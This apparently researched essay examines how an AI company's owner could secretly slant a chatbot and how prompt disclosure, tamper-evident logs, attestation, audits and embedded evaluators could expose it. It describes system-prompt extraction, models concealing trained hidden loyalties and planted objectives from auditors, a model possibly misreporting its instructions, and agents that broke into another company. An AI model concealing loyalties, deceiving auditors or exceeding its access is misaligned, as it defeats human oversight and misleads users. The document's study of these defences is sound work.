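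Hidden instructions can be mundane. Tommy Hughes, a programmer, extracted what appeared to be the hidden API instructions for GPT-5, which mostly covered things like the date and how long answers should be. Willison couldn't confirm the text but thought it was probably accurate. He wrote that he would be much more comfortable with a hidden prompt if he knew exactly what it contained.

### Checking the text from outside

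Asking a chatbot for its prompt is the obvious check, but the result can be misleading, as it was with Grok 4 Heavy. In July 2025 an anonymous subscriber to this $300-a-month version asked to see its prompt, and it refused. Asked whether its instructions told it to refuse, it answered "Yes." This looked bad for xAI because its cofounder Babuschkin had written, in a post he later deleted, "We do not protect our system prompts for a reason".

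Willison then added two innocent explanations to his account. Formatting marks in the prompt may have kept the web page from displaying it. In another user's example, the text Heavy produced may have been the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, which it could have found by searching the web. The "Yes" isn't proof, since a model can be wrong about its own instructions.

An extracted prompt is more convincing when several people get the same words using different questions and different accounts. Volunteers share extracted prompts in collections like *System Prompts Leaks*, which includes prompts attributed to Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.2. Matching extractions still don't prove that the text is complete, because a model might leave out the same passage every time.

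An auditor can also test the published prompt by giving it to the same model through the API, putting the same questions to that version and to the consumer app, and comparing the answers with the statistical test that Kröger and Barkett used. If the app runs the published prompt, the two sets of answers should differ no more than two sets from the same system would. A match would be reassuring about the subjects the questions covered, but a mismatch would be harder to interpret, because the app may have search, memory or filters that the API version lacks, and the API may add hidden text of its own. Cryptographic proof of what is running would be stronger evidence than any comparison of answers.

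### What users want to know

Neumann and colleagues sorted 1,309 system prompts into seven topics, such as the AI's role, its values and its safety rules, then surveyed 109 people, who saw real examples of each topic. The participants used AI often, 44% of them at least daily. About 43% already knew that system prompts existed, and another 45% had suspected it.

About 68% of participants definitely wanted to know something about the instructions, and another 21% wanted to in certain situations, such as when asking for legal, medical or financial advice. They wanted this even though they accepted some of the arguments for secrecy: 73% thought security was a valid concern, and 40% thought the same of the risk that people would use published prompts as political weapons. Participants ranked biased worldviews as the most serious risk of the prompts themselves, and one feared that companies would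 "manipulate the AI to give answers that would benefit the companies".

More than half of respondents wanted information when they first used a system, when the company updated it, and on request in the settings. The full text was the most popular format, at 27%, followed by a summary at 23%. Although 79% wanted some influence over the instructions, only 8% wanted to edit them freely.

Even if the 109 participants had been a random sample, the 89% figure for those who wanted some disclosure would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. The participants probably knew more about AI than the general public, and they had just read about hidden instructions for much of the survey, which may have made them keener to see them. People who say they want the full text may also not read it, especially when it runs to 17,000 words. The wish for a notice after updates is more practical.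 A sentence in the app saying that the company has changed its instructions on elections, with a link to the new wording, would tell users about a change they would otherwise have no reason to look for.

### What a useful disclosure contains

The Future of Life Institute defines full transparency about prompts as publishing the exact text in use, keeping past versions and explaining the main decisions. An investigator looking for an owner's interference needs all three and a few more details.

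The disclosed text should be the rendered prompt, with every slot filled and every tool description included. A company can't publish every user's prompt, because the slots may hold names or details of past conversations. It could publish the version a new account receives in each country, and let each user see the full prompt used in their own conversation. Two users who suspected they were getting different instructions could then compare them.

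For each edit, the list of changes should give the reason, the products affected and the time it went live, which may be hours or days after someone wrote it. Even a self-serving reason is useful. If xAI had published a reason for each edit in July 2025, outsiders could have compared it with what Musk was saying in public that day. The list should also cover changes that don't alter the prompt, such as a new model version or a new rule about which model handles political questions.

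The company should also say which sources its search tool favours, demotes or blocks. Nobody outside the company knows, for example, whether an engineer favoured the conservative sites that Grok 4.7 cited when it recommended candidates. A published list would show this. Spammers might use details of the ranking formula to push their own sites up, but the company could name the outlets it has singled out without publishing the formula.

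Finally, the company should disclose every rule that mentions the owner, his relatives, his businesses, his political allies or his critics. Some of these rules will be harmless or even helpful, like the one telling Grok not to rely on Musk's stated beliefs. If the company has no such rules, it should say so in a dated statement signed by a named executive, covering training and search as well as the prompt. An owner who wanted to keep such a rule secret would then need that executive to sign a false statement, which the law treats more severely than silence.

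## Recording changes and requiring a second approval

A dated statement from a named executive is easier to believe if the company also keeps records that it can't rewrite later. Many software companies use change control, which requires a written request, a second person's approval and a log entry for every change to a live system. xAI had a review process in May 2025, but someone got round it. Engadget reports that the company then promised to have a team watch for bad answers around the clock. Such a team can notice an odd answer, but can't easily tell which change caused it without a log.

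### What to record and who approves it

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recommend access controls, tamper-proof logs and insider-threat programmes to protect AI systems against secret changes. They consider these defences significantly underdeveloped and doubt that market incentives alone will improve them.

To be useful to an investigator, a log has to cover every part of the deployed system that can affect an answer:

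| Part | What to save | Example of a quiet change it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, parameters and any steering settings | A retrained model under the old name |
| System prompt | Full text as the model receives it, with tool descriptions | A line that protects one politician |
| Prompt variables | The rules that fill each slot, and the values in use | A passage that only users in one country get |
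| Retrieval | Favoured, demoted and blocked sources | A newspaper missing from searches |
| Filters | Forbidden terms, checking models and stock replies | The owner's name on a list of blocked terms |
| Routing | The rules that choose a model | Election questions going to a different model |

Each request should name the person who wants the change and give the reason. If the owner asked by telephone, the request should name the owner, not the engineer who took the call. The approver should not report to either of them, and should see the exact difference between the old and new text and the system's answers to a fixed set of questions under each version. An edit on a political subject should be submitted separately from other changes, because a reviewer can easily miss one sentence among hundreds of changes, as may have happened with Grok's February 2025 edit.

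For training, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) suggest involving more people in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research group Forethought. One team would write the model spec, others would turn it into training data, and another would train the model. Someone confined to one team would find it much harder to insert a hidden loyalty. They also want several people to review all the code, although they accept that two people could conspire. Such checks could slow work down, and the records could expose a company to lawsuits. Davidson and colleagues therefore call for research into strong checks that cause little friction, because companies would be more likely to adopt them and keep them under pressure.

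Emergencies need a faster route. When Grok was praising Hitler, an engineer should not have had to wait for a second approval before stopping it. But an owner could call any annoying answer an emergency, so the rule should limit what an emergency change may contain. One engineer could be allowed to switch off a feature or restore an approved configuration, but not to add new text. The change would go into the log immediately and expire after a day unless a second person confirmed it.

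A company can easily reverse a change if it has saved the whole earlier configuration. But old versions can be dangerous too, like the instructions that xAI says were accidentally restored in July 2025. The company should therefore mark such versions as withdrawn in the log and block its servers from loading them.

### How a tamper-evident log works

An ordinary log is a file that an administrator can edit. With a tamper-evident log, outsiders can detect when someone deletes or rewrites an entry. A company could build one in five steps:

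1. Fingerprint each configuration. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code. The common function SHA-256 gives 32 bytes. Changing one comma produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one.
2. Add the hash to a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one, the root, remains.
3. Sign the root and publish it with the time, for example every hour, so that outsiders can keep copies.
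4. Attach a signed receipt to each answer, containing the hashes of the configuration, the question and the answer.
5. Let users, journalists and auditors compare their receipts and roots.

For a log of four configurations with hashes a, b, c and d, the root is:

root = H( H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ d) )

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means placing one code after another. To prove that the third configuration is in the log, the company supplies only d and H(a ‖ b). An outsider who has the third configuration computes c, combines it with those two codes and checks that the result equals the published root. If someone later alters the first configuration, a changes, and so does the root.

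Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a log of one million entries, or roughly 2²⁰, needs a proof of about 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, they take up about 640 bytes. A company would reach a million entries after 500 edits if it logged each edit separately for ten products in 200 countries. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026), a proposal for logging the components of AI systems, relies on the same logarithmic growth. A second short proof, the consistency proof, shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries, with new ones only at the end.

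A dishonest company could keep two logs, one for auditors and one for everyone else, and each would pass these checks. Two people can expose this if they compare their roots for the same hour and find that they differ. Both roots carry the company's signature, so it can't claim that someone else forged one.

The public log should contain configurations but no conversations. *VCT* (2026), a design for verifiable chat transcripts, explains that public logs are poorly suited to private chats. Users also edit their questions and regenerate answers, and in an ordinary log the resulting branches would look like forged histories. Any user's name or stored memories in the rendered prompt should also stay out of the log. The receipt can carry a hash of the whole rendered prompt, which the user could check if the company lets them see the text.

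If the company keeps a prompt secret, the hash alone may reveal it, because an outsider could hash a guess and see whether it matches. Adding a long random number to the prompt before hashing prevents this, and the company can give the number to an auditor later.

A log can also cover training. *Atlas* (2025) proposes one tree for each stage of a model's development, with each tree including the root of the previous one. An auditor could then trace a deployed model back to the training data the company recorded.

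### Logs already in use

The web has relied on such logs for years. Browsers use certificates to confirm that a site is genuine, but a careless or corrupt issuer could give an impostor a certificate for a bank's address. Certificate Transparency requires issuers' certificates to appear in public logs, where the bank can look for ones it never requested. Apple accepts a log only if, among other things, it never shows different people conflicting versions of its records. The system works well partly because browser makers can reject both certificates and logs. When an AI company writes the app, runs the model and keeps the log, no outsider has that power.

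Apple uses a similar log for the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, which it introduced in 2024 and describes in *Private Cloud Compute*. The public, append-only log contains hashes of all the code these servers run, and the phone sends data only to servers that can prove they are running listed software. Apple publishes the software within 90 days of logging it. Outsiders would see immediately that something had changed, but if the change came shortly before an election, they might not be able to inspect it until after the vote.

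Apple built this to protect privacy, but one feature would also help against quiet changes. The system that assigns requests to servers has no information about who sent them, so Apple can't use it to direct chosen people to an altered server. A chatbot company with the same design would struggle to give auditors unbiased answers while giving everyone else slanted ones.

In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, in a project that Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) describe from Google's side. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says proof of which software is running on the most sensitive components now depends on at least two independent suppliers. But Apple alone still approves the software, so the service is a precedent for outside checking, not outside approval.

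Meta's system comes closer to what a chatbot would need because it covers prompts. WhatsApp can send unread messages to a Meta model for a summary. In *Security and Privacy Assessment*, a review by the security firm NCC Group, Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025) explain that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, signs and publishes hashes of the software, the model and the system prompts, which the user's phone checks. The reviewers concluded that if Meta made the system add malicious instructions whenever a certain word appeared, the change would be detectable. By 2026 the same kind of check also protected WhatsApp's private AI chats, according to PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box*.

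Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, so a company controlled by one person can evidently build such a system. But outsiders had to sign a confidentiality agreement before they could read the prompts and inspect the model. At the time of the review, Cloudflare held signed files rather than a true Merkle log, so nobody could use a consistency proof to show that the list was complete. The reviewers also found that an attacker could have kept using an old, flawed version of the software indefinitely, a problem Meta then fixed.

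A second review, Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), found 28 issues, eight of them serious. It rated reliance on a single honest party as informational, and the risk that checks on private files might fail silently as low. Those ratings may be reasonable for a service meant to protect privacy, but both problems would matter much more if an owner wanted to change a prompt secretly.

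Google's equivalent, Private AI Compute, also has a transparency log. NCC Group's *Public Report Google Private AI Compute Review* covers the log's cryptography. Google says it plans further attestation.

### What attestation adds

A log shows which configurations a company has recorded, but the company could record one and run another. Attestation deals with this by having the computer's hardware sign a statement of which software it has loaded.

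The software runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that even its administrators can't read or modify. When the software starts, the chip hashes it and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The chip also signs a fresh random number from the user's device, so nobody can reuse an old signature. The device then checks the signature and the number, and whether the hash appears in the log. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the strength of this evidence depends on the hardware, an up-to-date list of approved hashes and trust in the manufacturer.

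For a chatbot, the statement should also cover the particular answer. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) combines a hash of the running program with hashes of the input and response. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) also includes the system prompt. It hashes the model's parameters once at startup and reuses the result to avoid hashing a huge file for every question.

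If the hardware is sound and the measurements cover the whole system, a log and attestation together prove:

- Which configuration produced an answer, because the chip signs its hash together with the answer's.
- When the configuration changed, to within the interval between two published roots or two attested answers.
- Whether two users got the same configuration, because they can compare receipts. Showing that everyone did requires receipts from all users, or software that refuses to run more than one version.

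The hashes don't prove the configuration was fair. As *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains, attestation identifies code without showing that the code is harmless. A prompt that tells the model to favour one candidate passes every check if the company has logged it, and so does a model with slanted training. The hashes also don't show who ordered a change, so an investigator still needs the written request.

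*Attestable Audits* (2025) goes a little further by linking an answer to the audit score of the model that produced it. A user could learn, for instance, that the model had passed a test of political balance, although that result would be only as informative as the test.

Attestation also covers only what the chip measures. Trail of Bits found, among other serious problems, that someone could compromise Meta's protected machines through settings supplied from outside. A chatbot that fills prompt slots from an unmeasured database would have a similar weakness. *AEX* (2026), a proposal for signed receipts without special hardware, states that its receipts can't rule out hidden prompts or hidden retrieval. The measured software should therefore refuse any instruction that isn't in the log. Web pages change too often to log in advance, so the receipt could include a hash of whatever the search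 returned.

Other proposals replace trust in hardware with mathematical proofs. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), a company publishes a hash of its model, keeps about 1 KB of data per token and supplies proofs for randomly chosen answers. If 1% of answers came from a different model and each check was reliable, 300 checks would catch at least one with a probability of 95%:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

*FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims for proofs that anyone could check on an ordinary computer while the system prompt stays hidden. Both proposals rely partly on the argument that cheating would save the company no money. That is a good reason to expect that a firm won't substitute a cheaper model, but an owner who wants to influence voters would pay for the extra computing.

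### When the owner can dismiss the approver

These measures depend on the company's cooperation, and an owner can dismiss the approver, change the process or have the log switched off. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that attestation offers no protection against a provider that controls the whole attestation system. Bakos Lang and colleagues worried less about attacks on the chips themselves because these require physical access, custom tools and detailed knowledge. An owner, who controls the building, could supply all three, but he would have to tell several specialists what he was doing.

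Davidson and colleagues, whose main concern is a leader using AI to seize power, say that security must withstand even the most senior executives. They admit that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but think them worthwhile because removing some would require other people's consent, and because many leaders would act only if it were easy. The second reason applies well to quiet edits. An owner who is angry about an answer may lose interest by the time an approver has asked for written reasons, though this delay does much less to stop an owner with a plan.

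An approver whom the owner can't dismiss would be a stronger check. Davidson and colleagues recommend independent boards with real oversight powers, but Musk can choose every director of SpaceX, so an approver appointed by its board would still depend on him. A trust like the one that can elect most of Anthropic's directors would be better, if it had its own right to appoint the approver. It would have to appoint someone full-time, since a prompt can change several times in a week and trustees could hardly meet that often. The approver would need a fixed term that only the trust could end early.

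A company can make that appointment harder to ignore by setting its servers to load a configuration only when it carries both the company's signature and the approver's. Dismissing the approver then wouldn't give the owner the second key. He would have to order engineers to replace the software that checks signatures, which would change the attested hash. He could still do this, but it would take more work than a one-line edit, and outsiders could detect it.

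An owner seems to have little reason to agree to this voluntarily. A large customer might demand it, and Davidson and colleagues consider contracts between AI companies and governments a particularly promising way to share control. But a government that shares the owner's politics might not object to a slanted edit, or might ask for one, so a trust accountable to neither the owner nor the government would be safer.

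Keeping the log outside the company protects the record of past edits better than it ensures that future edits will be recorded. If several organisations hold copies of every signed root, the owner can't erase the record of an edit he has already made. Davidson and colleagues suggest storing a model's hash in several safe places and checking regularly that it still matches. In Meta's arrangement with Cloudflare, as Bakos Lang and colleagues observe, the outside firms have contracts with Meta but no obligations to WhatsApp's users, so they have to stay honest mainly to protect their reputation. A better contract would let a regulator or a users' trust enforce it, and require public notice before anyone ended it.

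Hashes are also of little use if the company destroys the files behind them. Bakos Lang and colleagues suggest placing the private files in escrow with a third party, so that an investigator could later determine exactly what had been running. For a chatbot, the escrow would need to include the prompts, source lists and filter rules as well as the model.

An owner may stop the logging, and that should itself trigger an alarm. The company could sign a new root every hour, even when nothing has changed, and the custodian could publish a notice if one failed to arrive. Outsiders would then know within an hour that the record had stopped, instead of guessing, as they must with xAI's ageing GitHub page.

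The user's app could also refuse to connect, or display a warning, when it receives no valid receipt. Cloudflare notes, in discussing WhatsApp's website, that few people would ever compare hashes by hand, so software has to do it for them. The owner's company usually writes the app too, and could remove the check in an update. The owner would find it harder to change a browser extension from an independent group. A warning would prompt auditors to start saving answers and customers to ask questions, though it wouldn't restore the log.

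Requiring several people to take part in a change gives each of them a chance to refuse or report it. If each person independently has a probability p of doing so, the probability that at least one of k people does is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is 20%, this gives 20% for one person, 36% for two and 67% for five. The real figures are probably lower, because an owner can pick people who agree with him, and those who see a colleague dismissed may keep quiet. Staff therefore need a written right to refuse an edit that breaks the company's published rules, and a way to report it to someone outside the owner's control, in addition to any protection from whistleblower laws. Davidson and colleagues also want employees to keep their influence over AI development even after AI systems could replace them. Otherwise an owner could have AI systems carry out a change without any other human knowing.

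If AI systems do that work, it matters whether they too would refuse. Davidson and colleagues propose training models to reject requests to insert hidden loyalties or get round security, and setting them up to alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup. Anthropic's constitution lets Claude refuse to help with illegitimate power grabs, and a model doing engineering work could treat an order to train its successor to favour the owner as one.

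Such refusals would be unreliable. A model usually sees only part of a project, and an order to "reduce media bias" could begin an honest correction or a slanted one. Technical staff also retrain models routinely, and retraining can remove the tendency to refuse. Davidson and colleagues suggest that companies either avoid making models without such safeguards or require several people's permission to use them. They also say that protecting against misuse of fine-tuning needs more research.

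A model's refusal to help would be most useful against slanted training, where an owner might need AI systems to write thousands of examples. It would be much less useful against a prompt edit, because an engineer can type the sentence without a model's help. The deployed model could still decline to follow the new instruction or tell the user about it, but the text alone doesn't show whether the company properly approved the edit.

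## Independent audits and the search for hidden loyalties

Logs and published prompts show little about a preference that a company has trained into its model. A log only identifies the model, and nobody can read the preference in the model's billions of numbers the way they could read a sentence in a prompt.

In the worst case, the model has a hidden loyalty, which is a trained, undisclosed tendency to serve one person's interests. Simple questions are a poor way to find one, because the model may answer normally except on the few subjects where that person has something at stake, and it may not disclose the preference when asked. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) presents 56 models built with planted behaviours that the models rarely disclose.

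An auditor has more to work with in a white-box audit, an inspection with access to the model's parameters, training data or internal records.

### What an auditor can examine from inside

The training data is the most direct evidence. An auditor can search it for mentions of the owner, his companies and his critics, and check who added each batch and when.

The reward rules matter as much. During training, a company scores the model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. The scores come from people who follow written guidelines or from another model. An auditor can give that scoring model two answers that are identical except for a name. If it scores a defence of the owner higher than the same defence of a rival executive, the company has been rewarding favouritism, whether or not anyone meant to. This test might have explained why Grok 4 looked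 up Musk's opinions in July 2025.

If the company has kept earlier versions of the model, the auditor can use them as a baseline. The auditor can put the same questions to the old and new versions and compare their internal activity, or activations. In earlier work that Sheshadri and colleagues describe, an AI agent that compared activations before and after fine-tuning inferred the subject of the training much more accurately than agents that only questioned the model.

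Sparse autoencoders are another way to look at internal activity. They break activations down into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. If features linked to the owner became active while the model answered a question that didn't mention him, the auditor would know where to ask more questions. That activity wouldn't prove loyalty, since a model may connect a man with electric cars simply because he sells them.

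To learn what anyone intended, the auditor also needs to see the change records and talk privately with the staff who wrote the training examples.

### Experiments with planted objectives

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, is the best-known test of such methods. One group trained a model to exploit flaws in how answers are scored during training, and to conceal that objective. Four other teams, which didn't know the objective, then investigated the model with different levels of access. Three found it, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. Lamerton and Roger (2026) note in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that sparse autoencoders could recover the objective, but asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions.

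That is encouraging, but the test involved one model and four teams, and people who know the answer can't take a blind test again. *AuditBench* replaces the people with an AI investigator. Its 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and cover 14 behaviours, each trained in four ways. One behaviour is a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses, and another model judged whether any were right.

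With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. The tool used a second model to write many varied openings, which the suspect model continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant.

Tools that read or changed internal activity did less well. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confession, the investigator did slightly worse with them than with chat alone. One tool, which pushed the model's internal activity towards honesty, cut overall success to 22.3%. It often made models confess to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted effort on these false confessions.

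These results are a reason not to rely on any single tool, but they don't show that inside access is useless. The investigator couldn't read training records or interview staff, and a stronger model or a human expert might have made better use of the same tools. But Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow training like theirs may leave clearer traces than a preference that develops more gradually.

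One of the 14 behaviours is close to what an owner might want. The model gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. Chatting with the model rarely exposed this, and none of the tools for examining its internals helped. When the investigator had the model write the user's side of conversations, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. That clue let the investigator identify the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

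On the type of model that was hardest to audit, the average success rate across tools was only 22.2%. This affects how much an auditor should be reassured by finding nothing:

P(loyal | nothing found) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Here p is the probability of a hidden loyalty before the audit, d is the chance that the audit finds a real one and f is the chance that it accuses a clean model. If p is 10%, d is 22% and f is zero, an audit that finds nothing lowers the probability only to 8%. If d is 58%, as with the best tool, the probability falls to about 4.5%. *AuditBench* can't be used to estimate f, because every model in it had something to find, and an investigator with ten guesses may well accuse a clean model.

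### Searching for loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger provide some evidence on false alarms. They trained open models of three sizes to encourage users to take extreme actions that would benefit one politician, but only in narrow circumstances. The models showed this loyalty in about 70% of test conversations with those circumstances, and in at most 1% of conversations about a different politician.

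They then tried five ways of questioning the models, with 30 answers for each. Auditors who knew only that a model might have a secret loyalty got no revealing answers. Knowing what triggered the loyalty didn't help either. Once they knew the politician's name, between 0% and 17% of answers revealed something, depending on the method and the model. After a check by hand, the untrained models produced no false alarms.

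These percentages are shares of answers, not of audits. A rate of 17% means five revealing answers out of 30, which could be enough to start an investigation if the auditor recognised them. Where the observed rate was zero, the true rate could still be as high as about 2%, because each model gave 150 answers at each level of knowledge.

False alarms became a problem when Lamerton and Roger gave an automated auditing program the name and the circumstances. Each of the three trained models showed the loyalty in 40% to 50% of its 20 conversations. But the smallest untrained model gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of its conversations, probably because the program pressed it so hard. An auditor without an untrained copy for comparison might have wrongly concluded that a clean model had a hidden loyalty.

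Comparing results for several politicians helped to distinguish a real loyalty from general compliance. In one test of the middle-sized model, 18% of answers showed loyalty to the politician it was actually loyal to, against 4% to 8% for four others.

An audit is easier in one respect when the owner is the suspect, because the auditor already has a name to test. Suppose there are 50 people whom a model might serve and 100 circumstances that might trigger its loyalty. At 20 conversations for each combination, a full search takes 100,000 conversations. Testing only the owner and four comparable people takes 10,000. The narrower search would miss loyalty to someone less obvious, such as a politician the owner supports.

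Lamerton and Roger also had Claude Haiku 4.5 read 100 random conversations from the training data and rate how worrying each was. When 12.5% of the data was planted, seven conversations got the highest rating, and five of those were planted. When about 3% was planted, three got the highest rating, and one of those was planted. These samples are tiny. The first would have contained about 12 planted conversations, so Haiku gave most of them a lower rating.

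A large company's training data is harder to audit. If one conversation in 10,000 were planted and the reader performed as it did in the first sample, then in a million conversations it would flag about 40 of the 100 planted ones, along with about 23,000 ordinary ones. An auditor should therefore begin with material that concerns the owner or that arrived outside the normal process.

Inspection misses some planted behaviours entirely. Lamerton and Roger cite earlier research which found that planted behaviours can persist through later safety training, and they warn that more sophisticated attacks might get past checks on the data. They didn't test methods that look inside the model, which may do better.

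### An audit of a suspected loyalty to an owner

Suppose journalists notice that version 5 of a company's model has become more lenient toward the company's owner, and a regulator appoints an auditor. The numbers that follow are invented.

The auditor starts by writing down a falsifiable hypothesis: version 5 judges the owner more leniently than comparable people, and version 4 did not. She does this before seeing any answers so that she can't later pick whichever subject looks worst.

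Next she chooses four other executives with similar fame and records of controversy. She writes questions about real events, such as a broken promise or a safety fine. Because no two people have done exactly the same things, she also writes questions about invented events, changing only the name between versions. People who can't see the names score each answer as lenient or not. She tests the model with and without its system prompt, using enough varied questions to rule out chance.

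She then compares the versions:

excess leniency = (owner in version 5 − owner in version 4) − (others in version 5 − others in version 4)

The share of lenient answers has risen from 30% to 58% for the owner and from 31% to 37% for the others. His increase is 22 percentage points larger than theirs (28 − 6). Version 4 treated him almost exactly like the others, which undercuts any claim by the company that it was correcting an old bias against him.

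The auditor finds a batch labelled "media bias correction" in the data added between the two versions, containing 3,000 conversations that defend the owner. The scoring guidelines for that batch mention him by name. She asks the company to train a copy of version 5 without the batch, and in that copy the excess falls to four points. She also interviews the team privately. One employee remembers the owner demanding the change at a meeting, but two others don't.

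Her report should give a separate level of confidence for each claim:

| Claim | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Version 5 favours the owner | A 22-point excess, with the same pattern for invented events | Above 95% |
| The added conversations caused most of this | The excess almost disappears without them | About 90% |
| Someone meant to favour him | The guidelines name him, but the batch's label does not | About 75% |
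| The owner ordered it | One employee's memory, which two others don't share | About 50%, too low to accuse him |

She should call the loyalty hidden only if the model also denies or disguises it when asked. She should also list what she couldn't examine, since missing data could change the second and third lines.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An audit like this needs a company to open its training records to outsiders. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding independent evaluators in AI companies. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* explains that the evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, so they could observe training and speak with staff. Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Later that month Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord that commits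 them to outside auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic began giving outside evaluators employee-level access in October, starting with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters report published by NDTV as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. METR can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Evaluators in the lowest tier of access need Anthropic's approval to publish.

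OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models subvert human control. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests for six weeks. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will analyse training runs.

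This is less than Altman promised. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to staff. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

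The limits on interviews would matter most in an investigation of an owner, because somebody's memory may be the only evidence of an order. OpenAI approves a list of employees Apollo's team may speak to. If anyone else approaches the team, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. According to Apollo's terms, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the team can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or the team establishes it independently. Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, but an employee who knew of an improper order would still have good reason to keep quiet.

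Time is another constraint. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) recounts that researchers from METR and another nonprofit spent only six days on site when they investigated OpenAI's agents, which had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. The researchers had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than people.

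### Who pays the auditor and who sees the report

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the sensible standard that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally. Its arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is hard to reconcile with this standard, because Anthropic pays for that work directly and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

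Goodfire's independence from OpenAI is also open to question. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work and that its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve each member of the team, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce controls the rest of the text but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will publicly list the access it requested and which of those requests OpenAI refused.

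The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can also hear complaints about access. This works only if the committee is independent of the person under investigation. Under the same clause at SpaceX, the report would go to directors whom Musk had picked.

Transluce's summary of the terms doesn't cover what happens if OpenAI ends the pilot early. For a company with a controlling owner, the clause on early termination may be the most important. A regulator or an independent trust could choose the auditor and hold the whole fee from the start, so that the owner couldn't stop the work by withholding money. The owner could still cut off the auditor's access, but the contract could require the auditor to announce this immediately.

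The principles that OpenAI published in September include time to fix problems before the findings come out, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. This delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but a company told in advance about a political slant could remove it and then announce that the current model is fair. The auditor should therefore keep a copy of the original model and describe that version in the report.

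### Whether anyone is looking for political steering

Neither company has named political steering by its own leadership as a subject for these evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the subjects as alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Apollo Research had argued for deeper access in May mainly because of the risk that people lose control of AI systems, according to Apollo Research (2026). An evaluator could still come across a slant while looking for something else, and the chances differ between projects:

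| Evaluator | Subject | Chance of finding a slant ordered from the top |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Fair, because of its broad access |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons | Almost none |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Model tests, including whether models behave as intended | Low, if the slant was intended |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Some, because METR sets its own priorities within that run |
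| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Models that covertly work against their developers' intentions | Low |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Tests for deception, manipulation and exploiting flaws in scoring | Some, if it treats a slant as manipulation |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Faults that appear during training | Low, unless someone asks about it |

Apollo's project gets a low rating because it examines whether a model works against its developer's intentions. A model that secretly serves the head of the company isn't working against those intentions, at least as the head of the company understands them. Assessors could correctly conclude that the model obeys its developer and still miss the secret loyalty.

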